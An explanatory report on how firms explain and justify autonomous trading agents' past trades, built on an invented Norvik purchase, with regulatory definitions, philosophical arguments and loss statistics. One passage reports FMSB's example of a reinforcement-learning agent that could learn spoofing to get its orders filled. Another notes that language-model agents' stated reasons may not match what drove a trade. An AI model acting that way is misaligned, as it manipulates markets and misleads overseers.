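# Explaining the past decisions of autonomous trading agents: trust, accountability and the limits of explanation

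## Automated trading systems and the people who question their trades

A trading agent is an automated system that decides what to buy or sell, when and how much, within limits set by people. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms have been handing parts of this work to computers for decades. The first systems mostly moved paper processes onto screens. Later ones took over placing orders, and many firms now rely on automation for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body run by market participants. More recently, some trading programs have begun to learn their behaviour from data, so no programmer wrote down the reason for a particular purchase. If that purchase loses money, people have to work out the reason afterwards, and they may not find it.

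In an invented example, an agent buys 10,000 shares of a company called Norvik at $50 each on Monday. Two of its signals are on at the time. The momentum signal switches on when a share's price has been rising, and the news signal switches on when recent reports about the company are favourable. On Friday the agent sells all the shares at $47 each, losing $30,000, or 6% of the $500,000 it invested.

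### From data to fill

Several separate decisions come between the raw data and the finished purchase. FMSB traces them using the example of a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to its clients. The stages are much the same for a purchase of shares.

The system first collects market prices, the firm's own positions, and text such as news feeds, central bank publications and analysts' reports. In FMSB's case, a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) reduces the text to a signal, a number that represents good or bad sentiment. Language models are slow by market standards, so the dealer keeps them several steps away from any order. For Norvik, the system determines at this stage whether the recent price rise is strong enough to count as momentum, which news items concern the company, and whether they are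 good or bad.

A second layer of models turns signals into a position size. One model predicts the price, another compares the firm's current holdings with the risk it is willing to bear, and a third estimates what the trade will cost, including how far the firm's own buying will push up the price. The choice of size accounts for much of what people later call a bad trade. Of two systems with the same price forecast for Norvik, one might buy 1,000 shares and the other 50,000, and by Friday the first would have lost $3,000 and the second $150,000.

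An execution algorithm then turns the quantity into orders. A single order for 10,000 shares could move the price against the buyer, so the algorithm splits it into smaller ones, and a program called a smart order router picks the exchange or other venue for each. Before an order leaves the firm, automated checks compare it with limits on price, size and total position. FMSB stresses that these checks are separate from the AI. They cap the damage a faulty model can do, and would stop an order for ten million Norvik shares, but they do not test whether Norvik is worth $50.

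When a seller is matched to the order, the agent receives a fill, which is the quantity and price it obtained. These can differ from what it sought. The trade is then settled and reported to supervisors. Friday's sale goes through the same stages, so a question about the $30,000 may concern the decision to buy, the decision to sell, or any stage of either trade.

### Four kinds of system

Trading systems differ most in how they turn data into decisions. Four kinds matter for explanation, ranging roughly from the most readable to the most opaque.

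A rule-based trading system follows instructions that a person wrote, such as to buy when the momentum signal and the news signal are both on. Anyone who reads code can find the line that led to the Norvik purchase, and the same inputs will produce the same order next time. A long set of rules can still surprise the people who wrote it, but they can inspect every step.

A statistical model takes its rule from past prices. In the simplest case, a linear regression, the analyst supplies only the form of the rule:

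expected return = a + b₁ × momentum + b₂ × news

A fitting procedure then chooses a, b₁ and b₂ so that the formula matches past returns as closely as possible. With two inputs, a person can read off how much each contributed to the forecast for Norvik. Nobody can do this by eye for a model that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, or for a neural network with millions of fitted numbers. FMSB concedes that with advanced techniques it may not always be possible to trace an output to particular inputs.

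Reinforcement learning can do without a separate forecast. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually arrives at a policy, a mapping from the state of the market to an action. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

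Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In trading the reward is typically the return divided by its volatility, Rₜ = rₜ / σₜ. A 2% gain earns a reward of 2 when volatility is 1% but only 0.5 when volatility is 4%, so the program learns to hold less when prices swing widely. Because the policy maximises a sum over many steps, it may buy Norvik on Monday to build a position that pays off later. The system need not contain any forecast of Norvik's price that a reviewer could check. The resulting strategy may also be one that nobody intended. FMSB describes how an agent rewarded for good execution could, in principle, discover that it can help its own orders to fill by placing large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancelling them, which is a form of market manipulation.

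A language-model agent is a trading agent built on a large language model. It reads text and data and can state reasons in words. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, describe it as a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, in which the market's response is input to the next round. FinMem, an early design, sorts what it reads into layers of memory, with daily news in the shallowest and annual reports in the deepest. Later designs copy the staff of a trading firm, with separate agents acting as analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager. These agents debate before the system sends an order.

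Language-model agents come last, even though they are the only kind that can produce a plain-English paragraph about why they bought Norvik. The reasons come from *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Older oversight rules assume that the logic of a decision is written down, that the firm's book of positions captures the system's state, and that a tested version will do the same thing again on the same inputs. Language-model agents break each assumption. Their stated reasons can differ from what drove the trade, they carry memories between sessions that affect later orders, and their decisions do not reliably repeat. A vendor can also update the underlying model, so the version the firm tested may not be the one that bought the shares.

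Real trading desks mix these kinds of system. A-Team Insight, a publisher on financial technology, describes a desk with fixed, predictable engines at the core, reinforcement learning that adjusts routing and timing around them, and an AI agent on top that assists human traders. On such a desk, the question "why did the system buy?" can have a readable answer for one component but not for another.

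### What is in use at the end of 2026

Automated trading systems routinely use written rules and statistical models. In 2023 the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, examined four large firms that trade with their own money. Its report, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, found that 80% to 100% of their algorithms in liquid instruments such as futures and shares used price predictions from machine learning. Reinforcement learning was still a prospect, and some firms told the AFM that they might apply it to such algorithms in the near future. By February 2026 FMSB was presenting it, in an illustrative case, as a way to execute orders and adjust client prices subject to independent limits, but the case does not show how many firms do this.

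The same institutions have quickly adopted language models, but mostly for work other than placing orders. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production by late November. The finance professor Michael Sury describes its use at some well-known hedge funds in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Man Group's AlphaGPT drafts rationales for trades and flags anomalies in data, and Bridgewater's system requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade it suggests. CFA Institute, the investment profession's main educational body, describes a larger role for AlphaGPT, in which it autonomously generates, codes and backtests trading ideas (tests them on past prices), though it still doesn't trade on them. In February FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading. In April AFM judged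 in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that AI agents trading entirely on their own were still uncommon, and that people usually design the approvals such agents must pass.

A few small funds claim full autonomy. *Standard Signal*, a page by the start-up investor Y Combinator about one of its companies, describes a hedge fund in which AI researches and executes every trade. According to Knab's *No human in the loop*, the fund is opening to outside investors and reports a Sharpe ratio above 3. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, and 3 is exceptionally high. But the company is in Y Combinator's 2026 intake, so the record behind the figure is probably short. Autonomy does not require language models. XAI Asset Management, the subject of AI Street's *How this AI hedge fund updates itself*, runs a live fund with minimal human intervention,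 using statistical models that update themselves as data arrive.

Other ventures look autonomous but leave the final decision to a person. Bracket22, which the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn profiled in *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, consists of its founder, Brian Kelly, and four AI agents, one of which has the sole task of attacking the others' ideas. Kelly trades only personal money and decides on each trade. The firm has published its costs but not its returns. Gaps like this are one reason to read announcements with care. AFM lists exaggerated claims about AI among the risks to investors, and Alexander and Xiao (2026) point out in *An agentic bank?* that banks have no clear definition of adoption to measure themselves against.

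Some private investors have given AI agents more control over their money than large institutions have. In September, Small (2026) reported on agents that manage real money for these investors, in *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments*. The retail broker Robinhood also offers such agents, though Advisor Perspectives doubts that its customers will profit (*Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market*, 2026).

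Research prototypes far outnumber live autonomous funds, and their results need to be considered separately. Of the 185 studies Xia and colleagues collected, only 80 produced tradable actions and tested them in a backtest, simulation, benchmark or live market. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs, so profits in the other 33 may depend on treating trading as free. Public contests, in which agents trade real or paper money, are a harder test. Trading firms also run their own tests, such as the simulation for testing traders described in Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*. The language models often adjusted a price correctly after one piece of news and traded on it, but then failed to adjust again when more news came. Six months later, newer models did better but still trailed Optiver's human traders, though that may change if models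 keep improving at that rate.

Many traders nonetheless think full autonomy is distant. Those interviewed in November for St. Clair's (2026) *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* pointed to the danger of a rogue agent and the value of human relationships in their business. They have an obvious stake in the matter. Some of their managers, however, are considering replacing traders with agents. *AI could shrink trader roles*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, describes one senior figure weighing whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager. Even under that plan, a human's job would include answering for what the agents did.

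### Who asks about a past trade

According to CFA Institute, investment firms already divide the questioning of human decisions among several people: a portfolio manager proposes a trade, a risk team challenges the exposure, an investment committee approves the allocation, and compliance staff review the activity. FMSB wants responsibility for machines to be equally clear, with a named owner for each agent's code and another for its use in the business. Ren and colleagues write that after a loss, risk, compliance and audit staff have to reconstruct what the agent knew, why it acted and whether it had authority to act. Outside the firm, ESMA, the European Union's securities markets authority, directs national supervisors to a firm's pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, all of which the firm settled before the trade.

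On the Friday evening, then, the agent's owners can expect to hear "why?" from six directions, with a different meaning each time.

| Who asks | What they want to know about the Norvik trade |
|---|---|
| The trader | Which signal or model led to the purchase, and whether the agent should go on using it next week |
| The risk manager | Whether a $500,000 position was within limits, how much it could have lost, and which other holdings depend on the same two signals |
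| The investor | Whether the trade fitted the strategy they paid for, and whether the loss was bad luck or the mark of a bad system |
| The auditor | What data the agent had on Monday, which version was running and who authorised it, on evidence other than the agent's own account |
| The supervisor | Whether the firm had tested and controlled the agent properly, and whether its orders distorted the market |
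| The court | Who owed a duty to whom, whether anyone breached it, and whether the breach caused the $30,000 loss |

The reply "both signals were on" is true, and the trader can act on it, but the investor still doesn't know whether two signals were a good enough reason to risk half a million dollars.

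## What it means to explain and to justify a past trade

Finding out what caused the Norvik purchase and deciding whether it was reasonable are separate tasks, and a firm can do either without the other. Ethicists and financial regulators use several overlapping words for what they want from the firm, but they use them in different ways.

### Explicability and the words around it

Explicability is the demand that people can understand a system's decisions and that someone can answer for them. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a principle for AI. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent statements of AI ethics, which contained 47 principles, and found that five headings covered all 47. Four came from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The fifth,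 explicability, combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

Floridi and Cowls added the fifth principle, explicability, because the other four depend on it. People cannot keep a system from doing harm without understanding what harm it does, or hold the right person to account for a bad outcome without some idea of why it happened. Explicability combines intelligibility and accountability, but a fund can have one without the other. It might name a manager who answers for every loss its agent makes, even though no one, including the manager, understands the agent. Another fund might run a short set of readable rules that no one admits to owning.

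On 8 April 2019 the European Commission's group of independent experts on AI issued its ethical guidelines (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group's definition of explicability, quoted in AI4Media's *Ethics and Trustworthy AI Initiatives*, requires transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that are explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect. Where a system is too opaque for that, the group accepted substitutes, such as records that let someone trace and audit what happened. The need for explicability also varies with the context and with how serious an error would be, according to a summary of the guidelines, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). So a firm that cannot say why its neural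 network bought Norvik might still meet the group's standard by keeping good records, which is a much weaker requirement than a duty to explain the trade.

This broad demand covers four narrower terms: transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification. Transparency is openness about a system. PANELFIT's *Transparency* quotes the expert group as applying it to the data, the system and the business model. A fund could publish all of these and still not know why its agent picked Norvik. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches each output, as with the two-input regression in the previous section. An explanation is a true account of what brought about a particular trade. A justification shows that a particular trade was reasonable given the information and mandate the agent had at the time.

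Some sources define these terms differently. Solaimani and Long (2025), in *Beyond the black box*, a study of explicability in financial firms, treat interpretability as another name for intelligibility, and note that the EU group counted explainability as one part of transparency. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reports that financial authorities have no common definition of explainability. The definitions it collects differ in who has to understand what. It also cites IBM, which uses interpretability for a model's inner workings and explainability for the reasons behind its output.

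| Body | What it means by explainability | What might satisfy it for Norvik |
|---|---|---|
| US regulatory agencies, jointly | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | The formula that turned momentum and news into a forecast |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor | How far a bank's staff reasonably understand the system's decision processes and outcomes | Staff who can account for the purchase, even if no client could follow them |
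| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Easily understood information that lets affected people see how the system reached an outcome | A plain account for the investor who bore the $30,000 loss |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Understandable, transparent and relevant insight into how a system makes decisions | The facts that mattered for this purchase, in terms the listener can follow |
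| Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK bank supervisor | How far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | A description of the model without mathematics, which need not mention Norvik |

None of these five wordings requires anyone to show that buying Norvik was a good idea, so a firm could satisfy them all with a clear account of a foolish purchase.

### Three kinds of reason

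People confuse explaining with justifying because the word "reason" can mean at least three things. Philosophers of action distinguish what caused an act, the reason for which the person did it, and the considerations that really counted in its favour. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) illustrates the difference with a child who has hit her brother. She could describe the physical cause by saying that she raised her right arm and moved it forward fast, or she could give the reason she acted on, which is that he took her favourite stuffed animal. Her parent may accept that this was her reason and still deny that it was a good one.

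The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reasons explain an action only if they caused it. Someone can have an excellent reason to sell a share but sell it only because a friend did. Citing the excellent reason would defend the sale without explaining it.

The causes of the Norvik purchase include everything that made a difference to the order: Monday's prices, the news scores, the fitted numbers in the forecasting model, the position limit, and perhaps a software update on Sunday night. What the agent "took as its reason" means whatever the system treated as favouring the purchase, and the phrase leaves open whether a machine can have reasons as a person does. In a rule-based system this is the condition written in the rule, and for a language-model agent it may be the rationale that the agent states. In a reinforcement-learning system it may be only that buying had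 the higher expected reward. The considerations that counted in favour of the purchase lie mostly outside the machine and include evidence that rising shares tend to go on rising for a while, the expected gain compared with the cost of trading, and a mandate that allows shares like Norvik.

A good track record is some evidence that an unexamined decision was sound, but it is not a consideration of this kind, because it gives no basis for assessing the particular decision. Even if the fund has beaten the market for years, its manager can't show that the purchase was sound by saying that the agent made it. Robbins imagines the world's best heart surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asks why would not accept the answer that it was good to leave it there because the best surgeon in the world had decided to.

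### Why Norvik, why Monday, why that size

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An answer that compares what happened with a specific alternative is a contrastive explanation, and different alternatives can call for different answers about the same trade. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes modern AI as opaque in the sense that engineers know in general what a system is doing, but can't explain why it produces one output rather than another.

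Suppose that the agent uses the regression from the previous section, that each signal has a strength, and that the fitted formula is

expected return = 0.5% × momentum + 0.3% × news

Each day the agent buys the share with the highest forecast, if that forecast is at least 1%. It may invest at most $500,000 in any one company. On Monday Norvik has a momentum score of 2 and a news score of 1, so its forecast is 1.3%.

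*Why did the agent choose Norvik rather than Selby?* Their forecasts differ entirely because of the news. Selby, an invented rival, also has a momentum score of 2 on Monday, but its news score is 0, so its forecast is 1.0%.

*Why did the agent buy on Monday rather than the Thursday before?* Norvik's momentum score had risen. On that Thursday its news score was already 1, but its momentum score was only 1, so the forecast was 0.8%, too low for a purchase.

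The agent bought 10,000 shares rather than 20,000 because 10,000 shares at $50 each used up the whole $500,000, not because of either signal.

Momentum contributed 1.0 of the 1.3 percentage points in the forecast, so a chart that divides the forecast among its inputs would correctly attribute most of it to momentum. But the chart would mislead someone who wanted to know why the agent had passed over Selby.

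A description of the pipeline is a worse explanation because it can't account for why the agent bought Norvik on Monday but did not trade it on Thursday. "The system scores each share, forecasts its return and applies a risk limit" was true on both days. Robbins makes the same complaint about a technical description of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The program simulates many continuations and then plays the move it has visited most often. This is true of every move it makes, so it doesn't explain what was special about any particular move.

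Fund managers also offer performance attribution, which divides a fund's return over a period among its sources. It might show that shares with strong momentum cost the fund 0.4% last quarter. But the calculation uses only what the fund held and how those holdings performed, so the result would be the same whatever the staff's reasons for choosing Norvik.

### A test for fund managers

*The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade* (2026), a contributor's August post on a CFA Institute blog, proposes a test. The investor asks the manager to walk through one trade from the previous quarter and say which signals fired, what else was present, and why the model made its decision. If possible, the investor picks the trade. A manager can reuse a prepared description of the model at every meeting, but has to reconstruct a trade that someone else picked.

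The article sorts the answers into three grades. A strong answer names the signals behind the trade and explains the economic logic behind them. For Norvik, the manager might give Monday's scores and add that investors often react slowly to good news, which is why the model predicts that a rising price will keep rising. A standard answer gives the scores but not the logic. The article doesn't treat this as disqualifying, especially for complicated models, but suggests asking whether anyone else on the team can explain the logic. In a concerning answer, the manager cites the fund's overall performance instead, or admits that the firm trusts the model without understanding it. The model may still be good, but the manager can't show that the decision was sound.

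In the terms used here, a strong answer both explains and justifies the trade, a standard answer only explains it, and a concerning answer does neither. The grades don't cover a manager who justifies without explaining, by giving an attractive economic argument for Norvik that played no part in the agent's decision. This manager might well pass, because economic stories are easy to compose once the trade is known. The writer does worry that investors will accept a confident narrative in place of an explanation. The test is safer if the investor can compare the answer with what the firm wrote down before Monday.

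The article is one practitioner's opinion. The writer has repeatedly asked managers the question over the past year, but does not report how many passed or whether those who passed later earned better returns. The article is better evidence of what some investors want to hear than of which funds are good.

### Four hard cases

*A sound trade that loses money.* Suppose the Norvik purchase rested on accurate data and a well-tested model, but a fire closed the company's main factory on Thursday. The price fell, and the agent sold at a loss. The explanation of the purchase doesn't include the fire, because it covers only events up to Monday, when the agent bought. The fire doesn't affect the justification either, because no one could have known about it on Monday. The investor may also want an explanation of the loss, but that would describe what happened to Norvik that week rather than why the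 agent decided to buy.

*A profitable trade on a faulty input.* Now suppose the favourable reports were about a shipping company with a similar name, which the news service had confused with Norvik. The agent bought, the price happened to rise to $53, and the fund made $30,000. Robbins describes a similar case in chess, where a player makes a move because it leaves the pieces looking nicely balanced on the board, and it turns out to be the best move available. It was a great move, but nobody should take the player's advice on the next one. The Norvik case is slightly different because favourable news is a good thing to consider and only the data were wrong. The purchase may have been reasonable given the information the agent had. Whether the firm acted reasonably depends on whether an ordinary check of company names would have caught the mistake. The profit doesn't settle either question,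 and it makes people less likely to investigate.

*A trade that depends partly on chance.* Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. Suppose that, as a result, a language-model agent buys Norvik in 70 of 100 runs on Monday's data and does nothing in the other 30. If it buys in only 20 of 100 runs with the news removed, the news largely explains why a purchase was likely. Only the random draw explains why Monday's run was one of the 70. The firm then has to justify both the purchase and its use of an agent that might not have bought. That is easy enough if buying and doing nothing were both reasonable, but much harder if one run in 100 buys 50,000 shares.

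An explanation of a trade can be true without justifying it. Suppose five shares had equally good scores and the agent bought Norvik because it came first in the file. That may be the complete explanation, and an engineer could use it to fix the program, but it gives the investor no reason to prefer Norvik. The fund may still be able to defend the purchase by showing that any of the five was worth buying, but the explanation itself doesn't show this.

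### The argument in five steps

The case for requiring explanations of past trades can now be set out as an argument.

1. Even a sound trading agent loses money on many of its trades.
2. So the result of one trade says little about the quality of the decision behind it.
3. People who rely on the agent, or who must judge it, therefore need to see what the decision rested on.
4. An explanation given afterwards can show them.
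5. So trading agents should be able to explain their past trades.

The first two steps are about markets and statistics. The third is about people, and one could object that investors who dislike the results can withdraw their money. The fourth is a technical claim that is true of a rule-based system but open to serious doubt for a neural network. Even if all four hold, the conclusion also assumes that seeing the grounds is worth what it costs, since a firm might have to give up a more profitable model for one it can explain.

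### Is explicability the wrong demand?

Robbins argued in 2019 that a principle requiring AI to be explicable is misdirected, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A child who hits her brother owes an explanation, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why, so it would be odd to demand that children in general be explicable. Many uses of AI likewise need little explanation. If a bank's software wrongly flags a card payment as fraud, the customer confirms the payment and the matter is over. Requiring every such system to explain itself would rule out useful tools for no benefit.

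Defenders of the five steps can accept most of this objection. The EU group had already tied the need for explicability to the severity of a possible error, and a fund need not explain every $50 adjustment to its holdings. But the fund doesn't know in advance which trades someone will question, and by the time someone does, it may be too late to recover the information the agent had. If any of its larger trades may need explaining, the fund has to be able to explain all of them. For an agent that handles large sums, the objection therefore changes the wording of step 5 more than its effect.

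Robbins's second, more fundamental objection is that an explanation helps a reviewer only if the reviewer already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, Robbins argues, the firm could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. For example, a lender who knows that debts and income matter, and that height and race don't, can code that as a rule.

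But a fund can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. It may be confident that momentum and news are proper grounds for buying shares and have no idea whether their weights should be 0.5 and 0.3, or whether news matters more when prices are calm. The CFA Institute article cites work by the economists Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who found that decision trees and neural networks pick up interactions that simpler models miss. Reviewers can also recognise a bad ground without a full list of good ones or a theory of share prices. For example, they can see that a company's place in a file is no reason to buy its shares.

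Robbins (2025) challenges step 4 in a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, arguing that machine learning is valuable because it finds patterns that people can't put into words. A post-hoc explanation, produced after the decision by a separate method, has to translate such a pattern into human terms, and nobody can check the translation without already understanding the pattern. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. Robbins also accepts that explanations can teach people something, as when chess players study a computer's surprising move. Such an explanation can still help a trader decide whether to keep using a signal, since the trader can test the suggestion on new data, but it is much less useful to an auditor who needs to know what happened on Monday.

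In the same paper, Robbins identifies cases where people can do without explanations, such as a game like chess, where a win or loss is clear and depends only on the players' moves. Trading also has a clear score, but Norvik's price on Friday depended on many things besides the agent's decision, so a single trade fails Robbins's test. It is among the decisions whose grounds people most need to examine. For these, Robbins advises against using opaque models wherever interpretability is required. A firm therefore still has to meet the demand for explanation, but should do so by using a model that people can interpret.

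Buijsman defends explanations partly for their practical benefits. People often disagree with a decision while accepting all the facts behind it. An investor may dispute the weight the agent gave to momentum, but must first know what that weight was. Developers likewise need to know why a system went wrong to correct it. Buijsman concedes that current methods often fail to provide this information, and proposes that the final decision must be explainable, but not necessarily every tool that contributed to it. At one health insurer, for example, software pays the claims it scores highly and an employee examines the rest without its help, so a person can explain every rejection to the customer.

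A fund could copy this arrangement by using an opaque model to suggest shares and having a portfolio manager decide on independent grounds. This would not help with a fully autonomous agent, whose output is the final decision. Buijsman also admits that if an opaque system produces better results despite the difficulties, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

Others would drop the requirement. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that explainability often fails the conditions for being a moral or legal duty. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, since the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. For trading agents, how well this works depends on how many outcomes there are. An agent that makes thousands of small, similar trades a day soon builds up a record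 that people can judge, but a fund that makes a few large purchases a year may need decades to do so. Until then, its investors have little to go on besides the reasons for each decision.

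## Why a sound trading system still loses on many trades

The agent bought Norvik on a forecast of a 1.3% gain. Suppose that shares with the scores Norvik had on Monday do gain 1.3% on average by Friday, and that each one either rises or falls by 6%. Then about 61 in every 100 such shares rise and 39 fall. Even an agent with a perfect estimate of the average would lose money on those 39, because it could not identify them from Monday's data. Real systems rarely have an edge that large, so they lose on more of their trades.

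### Why some error always remains

One reason is competition. If buying rising shares with good news reliably made money, other traders would buy the same shares sooner, raising the price until little profit remained. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competition can't remove all the profit. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything it could reveal, nobody would recover that cost. Traders would then stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting what it could reveal. Markets therefore leave enough mispricing to pay for the work of finding it, but not much more. A sound system can have an edge in such a market, but the edge is small and shrinks as others find it.

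Khandani and Lo measured a decline of this kind in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). They simulated a well-known strategy that each day buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the fall to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets, among other things.

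Even without competitors, most of a share's movement in a given week would come from events nobody can foresee on Monday. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how well the information in language-model agents' prompts predicted the returns of 56 large American companies, relative to the market, over the next five days. A score for favourable news had a rank correlation of 0.004 with those returns, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. Unusually heavy trading in a share had a correlation of 0.015, but Wang could not distinguish either figure from zero.

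Even real relationships in the market can weaken or reverse. Khandani and Lo's strategy profits when prices bounce back and loses when they trend. Norvik's momentum signal profits in the opposite conditions, so a change in the market can turn a good momentum system into a bad one even if its code stays the same. The change shows up only as losses, which at first look like ordinary bad luck.

A model can also fit chance patterns in past prices. Suppose an analyst tests 100 worthless rules on the same ten years of prices. By chance alone, about two of them will show average returns at least two standard errors above zero. If the analyst keeps those two and discards the other 98, the resulting strategy's record will be excellent but will give no reason to expect future profits. This is called data-snooping bias. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*,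 Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) find it among several faults in published tests of trading agents, many of which cover a handful of famous shares for a few months. The original study of FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for its trading in Tesla shares. Over the same six months, Li, Kim and colleagues got 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. Different assumptions about trading costs may account for some of the gap.

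Finally, an agent's own orders move prices against it. Wang's simulation estimates the effect with a common rule of thumb:

price impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

If a million Norvik shares trade on a typical day and the daily volatility is 2%, an order for 10,000 shares raises the price by 0.2%, or 10 cents a share, and costs the agent an extra $1,000. An order for 40,000 shares raises the price by 20 cents a share and costs an extra $8,000. A model can therefore forecast well enough to profit from small purchases and still lose money on large ones.

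### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Other people's orders can do far more damage. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds with excellent records lost large sums within days. They used computer models to buy some shares and sell short an equal value of others, so that their gains and losses from a general market move would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo describe heavy losses on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the overall market moved little. The losses continued on Thursday, and on Friday prices reversed much of their earlier movement. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable funds were down 5% to 30% for the month to date.

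Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' books, so they ran their simple strategy over the same week. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. The three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. On Friday the strategy gained 5.92% and finished the week down only 0.43%.

They suggest, tentatively, that one large fund or trading desk had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on credit investments. Funds with similar models held similar shares. The sale lowered the prices of shares they owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short, so these funds lost money even if nothing had changed at the companies. Many then cut their own positions, which pushed prices further. A follow-up paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, supports this account by showing that a simulated market-making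 strategy lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. The paper also finds that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year.

A fund that cut its positions on Thursday missed much of Friday's recovery, while one that traded like the simulated strategy and held on would almost have broken even. Cutting could still have been the right decision, because nobody could be sure of a rebound on Thursday, and a few more days of similar losses might have ruined a fund that waited. But the funds had chosen in advance how much to borrow. A fund with $8 of long and short positions for every $1 of capital, four times the ratio in the simulation, would have lost about 27% over the three days. An investor could fairly blame the size of that loss on a bad decision to borrow so much, even if its timing was bad luck.

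### What one loss shows

Suppose a sound agent has a hit rate of 52%, meaning that 52% of its trades make money. Suppose also that every gain or loss is $30,000, and that the result of one trade has no bearing on the next. Its average profit per trade is

0.52 × $30,000 − 0.48 × $30,000 = $1,200

An average profit of $1,200 per trade adds up to $3 million over 2,500 trades. An agent that trades on coin flips has a hit rate of 50% and makes nothing on average.

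Then the agent loses on Norvik. The sound agent loses 48% of the time and the coin-flipper 50%, so a loss is about 1.04 times as likely (0.50/0.48) if the agent has no skill. An investor who had thought skill and no skill equally likely should now put the chance that the agent is sound at 49%. Even ten losses in a row are only about 1.5 times as likely without skill as with it.

A run of losses can expose a breakdown long before anyone can tell a small edge from none. Ten straight losses are about 165 times as likely to come from a broken agent that loses 80% of the time as from a sound one.

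To detect the small edge, the investor has to wait until the gap between 52% and 50% is large compared with the variation that chance produces. For a coin-flipper, the standard error of the hit rate after n trades is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n

Two standard errors equal 2 percentage points after 2,500 trades, or about ten years at one trade per working day. Even then, a sound agent has only an even chance of reaching a 52% win rate, because its results vary too. The investor needs about 5,000 trades for the agent to have an 80% chance of clearing the two-standard-error threshold. After only 100 trades, the sound agent has a 31% chance of more losses than wins, and the coin-flipper has a 46% chance of more wins than losses.

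The hit rate also ignores the size of each result. An agent that wins on 40% of its trades makes money on average if its gains are twice as large as its losses. Investors therefore tend to look at the Sharpe ratio, and a similar calculation applies to it. The t-statistic is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard error, and analysts conventionally look for a value of at least 2. For a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of S and a record of T years,

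t = S × √T

A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 16 years of results, and one with a ratio of 1 needs four. A fund with a ratio of 3, like the one Knab reported, needs only about five months, but this assumes nobody singled it out for its results. Among hundreds of new funds, some will have five excellent months by luck, and those are the funds investors hear about.

Wang's results match the formula closely. Over periods of about a year, the 95% interval around an agent's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. An agent with a measured ratio of 1 might have a true ratio from about −1 to 3.

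### Five causes of the same loss

The $30,000 loss could have come about in at least five ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | What happened with Norvik | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | The data, model and orders were sound, and the price fell because of something nobody could have known on Monday | Nothing |
| Wrong model | Shares with rising prices and good news no longer tend to go on rising, or never did | The model, or the amount it may invest |
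| Wrong data | The news service attached another company's good news to Norvik | The data feed and the checks on it |
| Faulty implementation | The model called for 1,000 shares, and a software error turned this into 10,000 | The code, and the way the firm tests and installs it |
| Breach of mandate | The investor had ruled out companies like Norvik | The controls, and perhaps the investor's compensation |

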